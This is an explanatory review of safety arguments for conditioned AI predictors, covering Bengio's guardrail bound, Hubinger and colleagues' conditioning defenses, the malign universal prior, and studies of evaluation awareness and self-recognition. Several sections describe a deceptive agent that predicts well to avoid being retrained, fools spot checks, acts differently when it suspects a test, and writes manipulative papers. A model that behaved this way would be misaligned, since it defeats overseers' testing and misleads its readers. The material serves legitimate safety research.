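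A "guardrail" then uses the predictor's own estimates to compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without publication. For the bank with a 30% risk, only a forecast of 99% qualifies. Publishing it would raise the log-odds of failure from about −0.8 to 4.6, so a guardrail with a reasonable limit would withhold it. The design relies on withholding being the cautious option, which may be wrong if the lack of a forecast frightens customers.

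### What the safety bound leaves out

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Here "dangerous" means that using the predictor, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm above an accepted limit. The bound is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest fraction of predictors at any level of training error that are dangerous before training. C, which is unrelated to Heitzig's set, is the most that training can multiply that fraction at any level. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. If C is instead a million, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out.

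The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favoring dangerous predictors, and that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

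The independence assumption makes this number far too reassuring. One mistaken belief about what harms vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 in 1,000 predictors at some level of error had such a belief, R would be at least 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as a rough illustration and accept that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of error would be evidence against a small R, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

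The argument also requires an unbiased starting point, meaning that nobody has engineered the initial assumptions or the data to steer events. The data has to separate direct observations from claims, so that a web page counts as evidence that someone wrote something, not that it is true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of asking for the text an author would write, which gives a malign simulated author much less opportunity to influence the answer. But the paper describes what this labeling has to achieve without giving a method for it, and the design doesn't start from an existing language model.

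The bound measures harm as an ideal reasoner with the same data and starting assumptions would judge it. That reasoner can also miss a hazard that the data doesn't reveal. The argument also depends on the ideal reasoner's published answers staying within the accepted risk. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could still add up to serious harm. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The guarantee also applies to only one predictor at a time, so it doesn't settle what happens when several predictors read and anticipate each other's forecasts.

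## What a situationally aware predictor can infer, and which defenses survive it

Under each defense, a predictor reasons about circumstances that differ from its own, such as a world with ruined chip factories, the year 2015, or a forecast that nobody reads. Besides the words in the prompt, a situationally aware predictor can use evidence that the user didn't supply, such as how developers built the predictor and why people write prompts.

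### Recognizing a prompt

Suppose a user gives a predictor invented reports of an earthquake that destroyed the world's chip factories. For a predictor that doesn't know about prompting, the main explanations are a real disaster and a hostile AI that staged one. A predictor trained on examples of people prompting language models could also infer that somebody made the reports up to see what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues expect the predictor to favor this explanation if the reported events are improbable enough.

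The model's output then depends on what it has learned to predict. If it predicts how the given text continues, it will write what the user would have written in a longer prompt, perhaps another press statement or some instructions. If it instead predicts what its camera would show had the reports been genuine, it can recognize that they aren't and still write the research paper the user wants, just as a historian can describe how a war would have gone without a certain battle while knowing that the battle took place.

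The second kind of model is the useful one, but it brings back the hostile author. In the invented example below, a hostile superintelligence has a baseline probability of 1 in 10,000, as before, and the disaster has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

| Explanation for the reports | Probability before comparing explanations | Share if the model predicts whatever comes next | Share if it treats the reports as genuine observations |
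|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a prompt | 1 in 100 | 98.9% | 0% |
| A hostile AI staged the reports | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 91% |
| The disaster happened | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

A model that extends the prompt is fairly safe here because it mostly imitates its own user, but its output is worthless. A model that sets aside the explanation that its input is a prompt faces the same 91% risk as a predictor that never suspected one. So recognizing the prompt does not make the useful model safer, and an improbable catastrophe is still a bad choice of conditional.

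Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether training will produce the useful kind of model, but they think it quite plausible. Even a model that faithfully predicts its camera can go wrong if its training data contains collections of prompts. A strange, isolated news report might be most likely to appear on the internet in one of those collections, in which case the model would continue with the next prompt in the list. Developers could remove the collections from the data, or users could add evidence that the text comes from somewhere else. Fine-tuning on the invented reports doesn't avoid the problem, because the user still has to prompt the fine-tuned model with a question.

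The no-AI conditional requires a model that predicts what its camera would show in a world where the reports were true. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to fix a model that only extends the questions it is given, since nobody can sell one. But they can fix it by training the model to give helpful answers, without teaching it to make the prediction the conditional requires.

### Why disguising a prompt may not work

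A user might prefer to keep the model from noticing that the prompt is invented. Hubinger and colleagues describe training a second model to distinguish real observations from invented ones, then using only the invented ones it classifies as real. This works only if the second model is as good at detecting fakes as the predictor. Date and source labels might also make the text more convincing, but a predictor that can account for invented news reports can also account for invented labels.

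The deeper difficulty is that some facts are much easier to check than to forge. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as a challenge to find them. A computer can multiply two candidate primes to check them in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding the right ones is far harder. If a prompt is set in 2060 and includes a news story that gives the factors, the user has to supply them, and a model that can do the multiplication will detect if they are wrong.

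Digital signatures have the same property. One suggestion for ruling out parody was to include signed endorsements from researchers in the prompt. Anyone with a researcher's public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the matching private key. A user would therefore need real researchers to sign endorsements of a paper that doesn't exist. Today's models can't check a signature just by reading it, but a model that can run code could do it easily.

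The user can leave out the details that are hard to fake and let the model treat them as unknown. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this may not help either, since the model could notice that exactly those details are missing. A newspaper from 2060 with no signatures, lottery results or long numbers would look odd. They doubt that anyone could be confident of having removed every clue.

Having an AI write the fake observations might make them more consistent, but the predictor could then recognize the AI's writing and start predicting that AI. Another option is to give the predictor only a second model's verdict, for example that a set of unseen reports describes a chip shortage. The predictor then has no invented text to inspect for mistakes, but it could still infer that someone is prompting it, since that is a good explanation for why it receives a verdict instead of the reports.

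For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues put most of their hope in a model that recognizes prompts and predicts its camera anyway.

### Recognizing its own words

A language model writes a long document one token at a time, reading everything so far before adding the next. By the tenth page of a research paper, most of its input is text it wrote. If it recognizes this, it may infer that the most likely next words are whatever it is about to write.

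That makes every continuation correct. Under the logarithmic score from the first section, a predictor whose own probabilities pᵢ also determine the outcome has an expected score of

Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

This reaches its maximum of zero whenever one continuation has a probability of 1, whatever that continuation is. A predictor that maximized its score could therefore get a perfect score by repeating a single word forever. A predictor that only reports its estimates would have nothing outside itself to estimate. As Hubinger and colleagues say, it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about the output.

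Alternatively, a model could ignore where the earlier pages came from and predict what would follow if they had appeared on the internet. This too depends on how training generalizes.

A model can recognize its own writing if it is better at detecting unrealistic text than at producing realistic text. For example, it might write a proof on page three and detect on page four a hole that no competent mathematician would have left. If it is better at producing realistic text, it won't be able to distinguish its pages from human ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect detection to be easier in general, for the same reason that checking factors is easier than finding them, although the reverse holds for some problems.

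Small clues add up over a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a human is writing, and each page it produces contains evidence that is twice as likely if the author is a machine. After ten pages, the odds of a machine author have grown by a factor of 1,024, and the two explanations are about equally likely. Even if the user's prompt carefully described a world without AI, the model's own pages are now evidence of a machine author. The defense can then fail even if the model doesn't conclude that it is the author, because it may attribute the pages to some other AI, including a hostile one.

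Shorter outputs reduce this risk, as does having a person rewrite the draft before the model continues, but neither option appeals to a user who wants a textbook.

### Inferring AI from its own existence

A model can also use the fact that it exists. For any history H that fits the prompt,

P(H | prompt, the model exists) ∝ P(the model exists | H) · P(H | prompt)

Suppose someone prompts a 2026 model with reports that an earthquake in 2015 destroyed most chip factories. The user hopes for a long shortage with little AI research. Going by the reports alone, the model gives a 90% probability to a long shortage and 10% to a quick recovery. But a model like itself would certainly exist by 2026 after a quick recovery, and would have only a 1% chance of existing after a long shortage. Taking its own existence into account raises the probability of a quick recovery from 10% to 92%, and the delay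 the user wanted has mostly gone. (The numbers are invented.)

The worry is that a model might hold its own existence fixed whatever the prompt describes, and so predict that every history leads to advanced AI. A model need not reason this way, just as a historian who imagines a different war doesn't insist that the alternative must still lead to his own birth.

Future disasters are less exposed to this problem, because an earthquake in 2027 is consistent with the existence of a model built in 2026. However, the model then also exists in the world it is predicting, along with people who could keep using it. The defense in the last section required a world with no powerful AI at all, so that predictors could not anticipate one another. A situationally aware model has direct evidence against that world unless the disaster also destroyed the model.

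Hubinger and colleagues note that a past-only model could still learn something about later events from itself. Its size, its design and the amount of text it was trained on are evidence about the people who built it. A very large model whose text stops in 2019 could infer that AI development continued after that. To do this, a model needs some way of noticing what it is, and a model trained only on 1913 newspapers would not get one from its text. Chat training that tells the model it is an AI assistant would provide one, so a developer who wants to keep a past-only model ignorant of later events should leave that training out.

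The model may also be wrong about when it was built. If its training text ends in 2019 and a user asks about 2022, it may assume that it already existed in 2022 and people were reading its forecasts then. It could then choose predictions that would come true if those people acted on them. Hubinger and colleagues think this failure may be acceptable, because a forecast that would cause a bank run in an imagined 2022 may not affect its actual readers. They are more worried about a forecast that would influence readers in almost any history.

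### Knowing that an event is over

A predictor's ignorance of the date can be dangerous too. Asking about past events is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, since nothing a predictor writes today can change last year's bank failures, but this requires the predictor to know that those events are in the past. If it thinks the present is 2023, it may treat a question about 2024 as one about the future and take its own influence into account.

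A model can easily make this mistake. In verb-tense tests, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model's grammar implies is usually close to its training cutoff, and people often use a model for years after that. So if a developer removes every clue about the date to keep the model from recognizing an invented past, the developer also removes the knowledge that makes questions about the past safe.

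A no-AI conditional has no such requirement. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model should be able to predict a counterfactual world whether or not it believes it is in that world, since it only has to answer as if it were.

### One camera or every possible camera

The remaining inference is about where the model's data comes from. Hubinger and colleagues contrast two ways a predictor might represent its camera. It could have a fixed idea of a physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and consider only processes of that kind, though it may be unsure about details like how the developers filtered the text. Or it could be a "general inductor", which considers every process that could have produced its data and weighs them by how well they fit.

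The model's observations might all come from a simulation run by some AI or civilization that intends to change them at a chosen moment. A general inductor that gives this hypothesis enough weight will sometimes predict the change. If the simulator would insert a flawed alignment paper when someone asks for one, the model will write that paper, and the user in the real world will read it. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A model that predicts only the output of one specific physical camera is immune, because data from a simulated website doesn't come through that camera.

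### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The best-known argument that simulations could dominate a predictor's beliefs concerns an idealized method called Solomonoff induction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a detailed account of it. The method treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation for its data. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. For a string of data d, the total weight is

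M(d) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with d

and the probability that x comes next is M(dx) / M(d). The weights before any data arrives are the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it is a standard model of what ideal reasoning from data might look like.

Paul Christiano first argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign", according to *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024). The argument starts with a predictor whose data comes from a camera. The obvious explanation for the data is a program that runs the laws of physics and reads off what this camera records. The laws may be short, but the program also has to pick out one camera from everything in the universe, which takes many bits.

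A program could run a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent life eventually evolves. The program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, because they develop from the laws. Some of them might realize that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could work out what data those people are feeding into it and reproduce that data in their own universe, at a spot where a short program would be likely to read it. A program that runs their universe and reads that spot would then fit the predictor's observations so far as well as the true explanation does. At an important moment, the inhabitants could change the data to suit their aims.

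Which program has more weight depends on their lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take 200 bits in either universe. Finding the camera in ours takes 300 more. In the other universe, the spot where the inhabitants put their data takes 50 bits, and their choice of this predictor over others takes 100. If only one civilization in 1,000 would try this at all, that adds another 10. The totals are 500 bits for the truth and 360 for the simulators, who therefore have 2¹⁴⁰ times as much weight. If finding the camera took only 100 bits, the truth would have 2⁶⁰ times as much weight as the simulators. (All the lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

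*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a good explanation of why finding the camera adds so much to a program's length. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it doesn't favor a sensor attached to a machine over the inside of a star as the source of its data. The simulators only care about data that somebody will use to make decisions, so their program needs almost no extra code to restrict the source in this way, while the true explanation needs extra code to do so.

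Wyeth's point suggests that situational awareness could reduce the danger. A model that already knows it is a language model, trained by a particular company on text from the web, needs very few extra bits to locate the real source of its data. The ideal method is vulnerable partly because it lacks that knowledge. But a model that knows people will use its answers to make important decisions also knows that it would be worth simulating.

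### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the inhabitants of a program can't see its output. For every program that reads a 1 from a certain spot, an equally long one reads a 0 there, and nothing inside the universe shows which is running. The inhabitants therefore wouldn't know where to put their message or how to write it. The usual reply is that they don't have to be sure. They can spread their efforts over several of the simplest ways of reading out data, and their best guess only has to be more probable than a program that picks out one particular camera on Earth.

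Wyeth lists further obstacles. The other universe must be simple but also produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals trying to do the same thing. Wyeth accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

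They also disagree about whether the suspicion fades. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines a civilization that runs a trillion copies of our world and alters some of them. Pointing to one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, but a trillion copies together make up for that. After altering a copy, the civilization can stop it and start a new one from the unaltered present, so the simulations don't lose weight as time passes. Wyeth answers that each explanation also has to specify when the alteration happens. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so a predictor that keeps observing nothing strange should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. That could take many years, though, and the important moments would be the last to become safe.

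nostalgebraist objects that the simulators would need to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, although they have less computing power than it takes to use it. They live inside one program, and the prior runs all of them. A reply in the same discussion argues that such gaps are common, because most problems have both efficient and very wasteful solutions. An inefficient method could therefore be predictable to someone who could never afford to run it.

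No real predictor can use the method discussed so far. A practical version has to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post defends such a version because its total error is bounded. If some efficient program of length K predicts the data well, the limited method will lose at most about K bits more than that program over its lifetime. This bound limits average error but still allows rare disasters. A predictor loses about 10 bits when it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that then happens, so a 300-bit bound allows 30 such mistakes, and the simulators would choose when they happen. Another participant notes that a limit on running time would probably exclude an exact simulation of our universe as well, leaving the method with approximations whose behavior nobody has worked out.

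*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives another reason why results about ideal Solomonoff prediction, whether reassuring or worrying, may not hold for a real predictor. The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Its defenders answer that different choices lead to the same predictions given enough data, and that computers can approximate the method. The paper argues that these two answers are in tension, because the approximations don't always converge.

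But giving up on Solomonoff induction doesn't remove the worry. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Solomonoff induction contributes little and that a more general argument about simulations reaches the same conclusion. If a predictor believes that 99 simulated copies of it exist for every real one, and cannot tell which it is, it should assign a 99% probability to being simulated. The predictor only has to believe that someone has a reason to run the copies, and it needs no theory of program lengths.

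There is no evidence that current language models reason about simulators when they predict text, and the argument depends on a long series of guesses about civilizations nobody has seen. It deserves less weight than the threat from an ordinary hostile AI. But this possibility is hard to rule out for a future predictor that searches through every explanation for its data.

### Why no prompt removes this suspicion

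A prompt can make a chip shortage or an honest newspaper more likely, but it can't show that the data is real, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. If σ is the probability that the model gives to being in a simulation before it reads the prompt, then the odds afterwards are

σ / (1 − σ) · P(prompt | simulation) / P(prompt | reality)

At best, a prompt is equally likely in both cases and leaves the odds unchanged. An improbable prompt may raise them, since simulators can make unlikely things happen. So σ, like the baseline probability of a hostile superintelligence, limits how improbable a prompt can safely be. A user can lower that baseline by asking about 2015, but an earlier date doesn't lower σ, because simulators can fake the data for any year.

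Simulators can also set the quantum random number that determines whether people ignore a forecast, even if no AI inside the world could. If the "ignore" result normally comes up 1 time in 100 and simulators would always produce it, conditioning on that result multiplies the odds of a simulation by 100.

But being in a simulation spoils a prediction only if the simulators interfere at the relevant moment, and in a way the model can anticipate. A model that is 50% sure it is simulated, but assigns only a 1 in 1,000 chance to interference with today's weather, will still produce a good weather forecast. Simulators would have far more reason to interfere when a model is asked for a full solution to alignment.

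The remedies therefore have to change the model. A model might never learn to consider simulations, because doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training. But if training produces a general search over explanations, that search will include simulations even if they aren't useful. A model could also refuse on principle to be influenced by simulators, as some people refuse to give in to blackmail. That makes sense for an agent choosing what to do, but a predictor's output is its belief about what comes next, so it has no separate action to refuse. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that real confidence would probably require interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to confirm that the model is predicting the output of one physical camera.

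### The defenses against an aware predictor

The table applies the four inferences to each defense, assuming that the model is aware but still only predicts.

| Defense | It recognizes the prompt | It recognizes its own words | It reasons from its own existence | It suspects a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about a future without advanced AI | Works only if it still predicts its camera | Long outputs point to a machine author | Little conflict, unless the prompt requires that no powerful AI exists | Grows with every improbable detail |
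| Prompt set in an altered past | Almost unavoidable, since the prompt contradicts known history | Same problem | Pulls the history back toward AI | An earlier date doesn't help |
| Past-only model | Harder for it, with no examples of prompting to learn from | Possible, but it knows of few machine authors | One clue about later AI that filtering can't remove | An earlier date doesn't help |
| Prompt in which nobody reads the answer | Works only if it still predicts its camera | Minor for a short forecast | No conflict, since the model exists in that world | Grows if the prompt depends on a lucky number |
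| Counterfactual oracle | Harmless, since the question is real | Scoring penalizes it | No conflict | Grows if erasures are rare |

The counterfactual oracle does best because it involves no pretense. The argument about its incentives already assumes an oracle that understands its situation, including that people will probably read its answer. An oracle that knew less about the erasure procedure might be more dangerous, since it could wrongly expect a reward for influencing people.

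Scoring also discourages an oracle from predicting its own words. If it starts a researcher's paper well and then drifts into what it would write itself, its answer will match the real paper poorly and lose points when the answer is erased. A prompted model gets no such correction, because there is no real paper from the imagined world to compare its answer with.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes this kind of oracle from one that has been made ignorant. The first knows that it affects the real world but has the objective of predicting a world where nobody sees its answer, while the second believes that nobody will see its answer in the real world. The post considers the ignorant oracle safer, since a system that doesn't know it can influence anything has no reason to try. But an ignorant oracle would be much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the model's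 knowledge of itself, or censor its training text so heavily that it could never work out that it exists. The post suggests that even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue.

None of this protects the counterfactual oracle from a hostile AI that writes the text the oracle has to predict. Past-only training keeps the probability of such an AI low for old dates, and it is the hardest defense for situational awareness to undo. But unlike the counterfactual oracle, it doesn't remove any incentive to influence readers. The two defenses can be combined, though each erasure would then require testing the model on a recent event, and training on the results would gradually teach the model about the present.

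### Aware predictors and aware agents

So far, the model has used its self-knowledge only to predict, but an agent with its own goal could have the same knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as tracking what its camera will show and outputting that. A deceptive agent that wants paperclips instead tracks the number of paperclips in the world and outputs whatever will increase it. During training, such an agent makes good predictions so that the developers will keep it.

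Such an agent would understand a prompt about a world without AI and could write a convincing paper from that world. The prompt would affect the paper's style and setting, but the agent would choose the contents for their effect on the real reader. No conditional can fix this, because a conditional changes what a predictor expects to see, and the agent isn't reporting what it expects.

Conditionals even make deception easier, because nobody can check a paper from an imaginary 2035 against a real one. Users could check whether the predicted world changes in believable ways, but Hubinger and colleagues put little trust in spot checks of a deceptive model. The model might recognize the check, need only one deceptive answer to succeed, or risk being caught.

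Training weakens an agent that mistakes a training question for a real one and gives a manipulative answer. But it also rewards an agent that reliably tells the two apart, or that behaves well whenever it is unsure.

Awareness is necessary for this kind of deception but not sufficient for it. Hubinger and colleagues think that training on pure prediction is less likely to produce a deceptive agent than most other training, because "predict the next token" is about as simple as any goal the agent could have instead. A model also gains little from knowing about itself when it predicts ordinary text, so awareness may come late. They don't expect it to stay absent forever, because it would eventually help a model predict how developers filter their data, what papers about similar models will report, and what other AI systems will write.

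The physical camera protects the model against imagined simulators, but the model has to store some definition of the camera, including how it applies in unfamiliar situations. A general inductor doesn't need that definition, and neither does a deceptive agent, which can work out what the developers want to see whenever it needs to. If training favors simpler models, it may therefore favor either of these over the predictor that the defenses need. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the data collection itself as simple as possible, so that the right camera is simpler to describe.

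## What current models know about their situation, and whether they still predict

The defenses depend on what a model knows about its situation and on whether it still predicts text. Researchers have measured parts of both. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are the closest existing models to pure predictors. But most of the measurements come from assistants, the further-trained models that people use, and results for one kind may not hold for the other.

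### Telling a test from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI conversations, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked twelve assistants up to five either-or questions about each record, such as whether the exchange was a real task or a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The assistants scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

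Writing style confounds the measurement. Every judge in a side experiment rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The model is also asked the question outright, so the test gives roughly an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted.

Some assistants bring up the possibility that they are being evaluated without being asked. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. These rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared.

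For base models, the best evidence is from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six open models they tried, the probe could separate ordinary user messages from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Picking the best layer inflates the result, however, and at several layers the probe did worse than chance on the Olmo models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found such a distinction inside models that had not been trained to make it.

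The developers of Olmo3 publish the model at each stage of training, and the base version already separated the two kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning on example answers made the separation clearer, and later stages changed it little. The models rarely mentioned a test, though. The table gives the share of answers in which a judge model saw any sign of awareness, usually a weak or ambiguous one:

| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
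|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base model may have produced this result without knowing anything about itself. To predict text, it has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and a benchmark question reads differently from a stranger's request for help with a cover letter. But the same skill would help it recognize that an invented report of a chip shortage is a prompt. None of these experiments used invented news, so how well a base model would detect it is unknown.

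### Recognizing their own text

The last section raised the possibility that a predictor writing a long document would recognize its own earlier pages and start predicting itself. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant, had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Chat replies may just be easier to predict, so they also had five assistants read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

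The base version of Olmo3-32B was essentially no more certain on its own text than on other text. After fine-tuning on example answers, it was more certain on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences extended the effect to wherever that text appeared, and reinforcement learning widened it. Among assistant models, the effect was absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

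*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work that found the same pattern, in which the assistant version of Llama-3-8B recognized its own writing and the base version did poorly. A base model may do poorly because it is bad at answering questions, but the entropy measurement doesn't require it to answer any. So the evidence is fairly reassuring about long outputs from base models. But it comes from simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and a stronger base model halfway through writing a textbook would have much more evidence about whether the text was its own.

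Results for assistants conflict. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten assistants write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, then asked each assistant to pick the author from a list of all ten. The assistants were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. When asked only whether they had written a text, they averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

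In G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did far better. Given one-sentence summaries of news articles, it labeled its own summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and human ones with a probability near zero. It also labeled its base model's summaries as its own with a similar probability. Telling an assistant's prose from a journalist's is easier than telling ten assistants apart, which may explain much of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because G. reports that the model also distinguishes its text from other language models' text.

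In *Know Thyself?*, AI assistants guessed which of ten AI models had written each text. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received at least 94% of the guesses, and the assistants' written reasoning often associated good writing with those families. A predictive model would make the same kind of inference if it concluded from an alignment paper's brilliance that a machine wrote it. But no human was among the options, so the experiment doesn't show that good writing makes a model suspect an AI instead of a human.

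### Text inserted in the model's name

One suggested remedy for self-recognition was to have a person rewrite the draft before the model continues, but an assistant may notice the change. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked assistants about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice as if the model had written it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never denied writing its own text. With the strongest prompting they tried, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

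The model often returned to its own preference without identifying the inserted text. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it went back to its original choice about 49% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they reverted. If a human editor writes in the model's style, the model might therefore undo the edits without noticing that someone else wrote them.

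Some of this ability is shallow. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited as a clue the hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the inserted messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. The model was also good at spotting foreign turns in coding sessions but near chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern.

### News from after the training cutoff

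The verb tenses a base model uses imply a current year close to its training cutoff. But when van Adrichem and colleagues had base models complete sentences such as "The year is", the answers varied with the prompt. The answers from the two Olmo2 base models averaged 2011 and 2016, and the models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning on example answers, both answered 2023 every time, with a probability above 50%. So a model learns to state a current year mostly when it is trained as an assistant.

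The year a model states and the year its verbs imply are hard to change together. Fine-tuning on examples with altered years brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly could bring the implied year within six years of the target, but then the stated year hardly changed. A user who wants a model to treat 2015 as the present has to change at least these two dates, and possibly others that nobody has measured.

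Assistants can also reject a correct date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the date once it could search the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a real newsletter from November 2025 as part of an "imagined future" and insisting that GPT-5 didn't exist.

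*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* is a user's account of asking Gemini 3 Pro ordinary questions about current events in February 2026. In its reasoning, the model called genuine news "alternate reality or satire" and speculated that the search results were simulated to test it, though it nearly always gave a reasonable final answer. People shared these anecdotes because they were strange, and they all concern one model family. Still, an assistant that can mistake genuine news for fiction is unlikely to believe reports of an earthquake that never happened.

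The reasonable answers are encouraging because Gemini apparently classified its evidence as hypothetical and then answered as if it were real, which is roughly what a no-AI conditional requires. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures something similar. It uses about 10,000 false facts, ranging from plausible errors to flat contradictions of common knowledge and including invented events from before and after the training cutoff. When Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt rather than asserting it as its own knowledge.

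Further training on such material made the model act on a prompt's false facts and mention the prompt less, even for facts it had not seen in training. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the model on documents about the fact. Such training could make a conditional more effective, but a model that stops mentioning the prompt may still take it into account. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, forecasts were suspiciously good even when the reasoning behind them showed no sign of later knowledge.

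### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Nearly all strong models have had extensive further training, so the defenses apply to these models only if they are still predictors. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that training with human feedback leaves the predictor intact and only selects which documents it predicts, much as a very good prompt would.

The usual training objective gives the idea some mathematical support. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer x a reward r(x). Training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

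𝔼[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained model and the KL term measures how far π has moved away from it. The best solution is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. It is what the pretrained model would predict if conditioned on the answer having passed a test, where the probability of passing is proportional to exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose that the pretrained model gives a helpful answer 1% of the time, and that helpful answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β at 0.2, the trained model gives a helpful answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.6% of the time. An answer whose original probability was exactly zero stays impossible, but at a β of 0.05, an answer with an original probability of one in a million would appear 99.8% of the time if it alone earned the reward.

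The formula describes the ideal end point of training, but training may stop far from it or produce a network that works quite differently. A developer can also make the penalty so small that it has little effect.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps less than it seems to. Developers usually train an assistant to say that it is an AI. If that training is a conditional, it conditions the predictor on an AI author. A user who then adds a report of ruined chip factories is trying to make AI authors unlikely, which conflicts with the conditional from training. Hubinger and colleagues list as an open problem whether developers could train models to predict humans instead without losing performance.

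### What would count against it

If fine-tuning only selects a conditional, some prompt should make the base model behave like the fine-tuned one. The prompt could be "soft", meaning a string of numerical inputs that an optimizer adjusts and that needn't correspond to words. A behavior that no ordinary or soft prompt could reproduce would be evidence against the hypothesis, but failing to find a prompt is only weak evidence that none exists. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest checking how easily further training restores the model's original predictions. If further training couldn't restore them, the model would be hard to describe as a predictor with a condition added.

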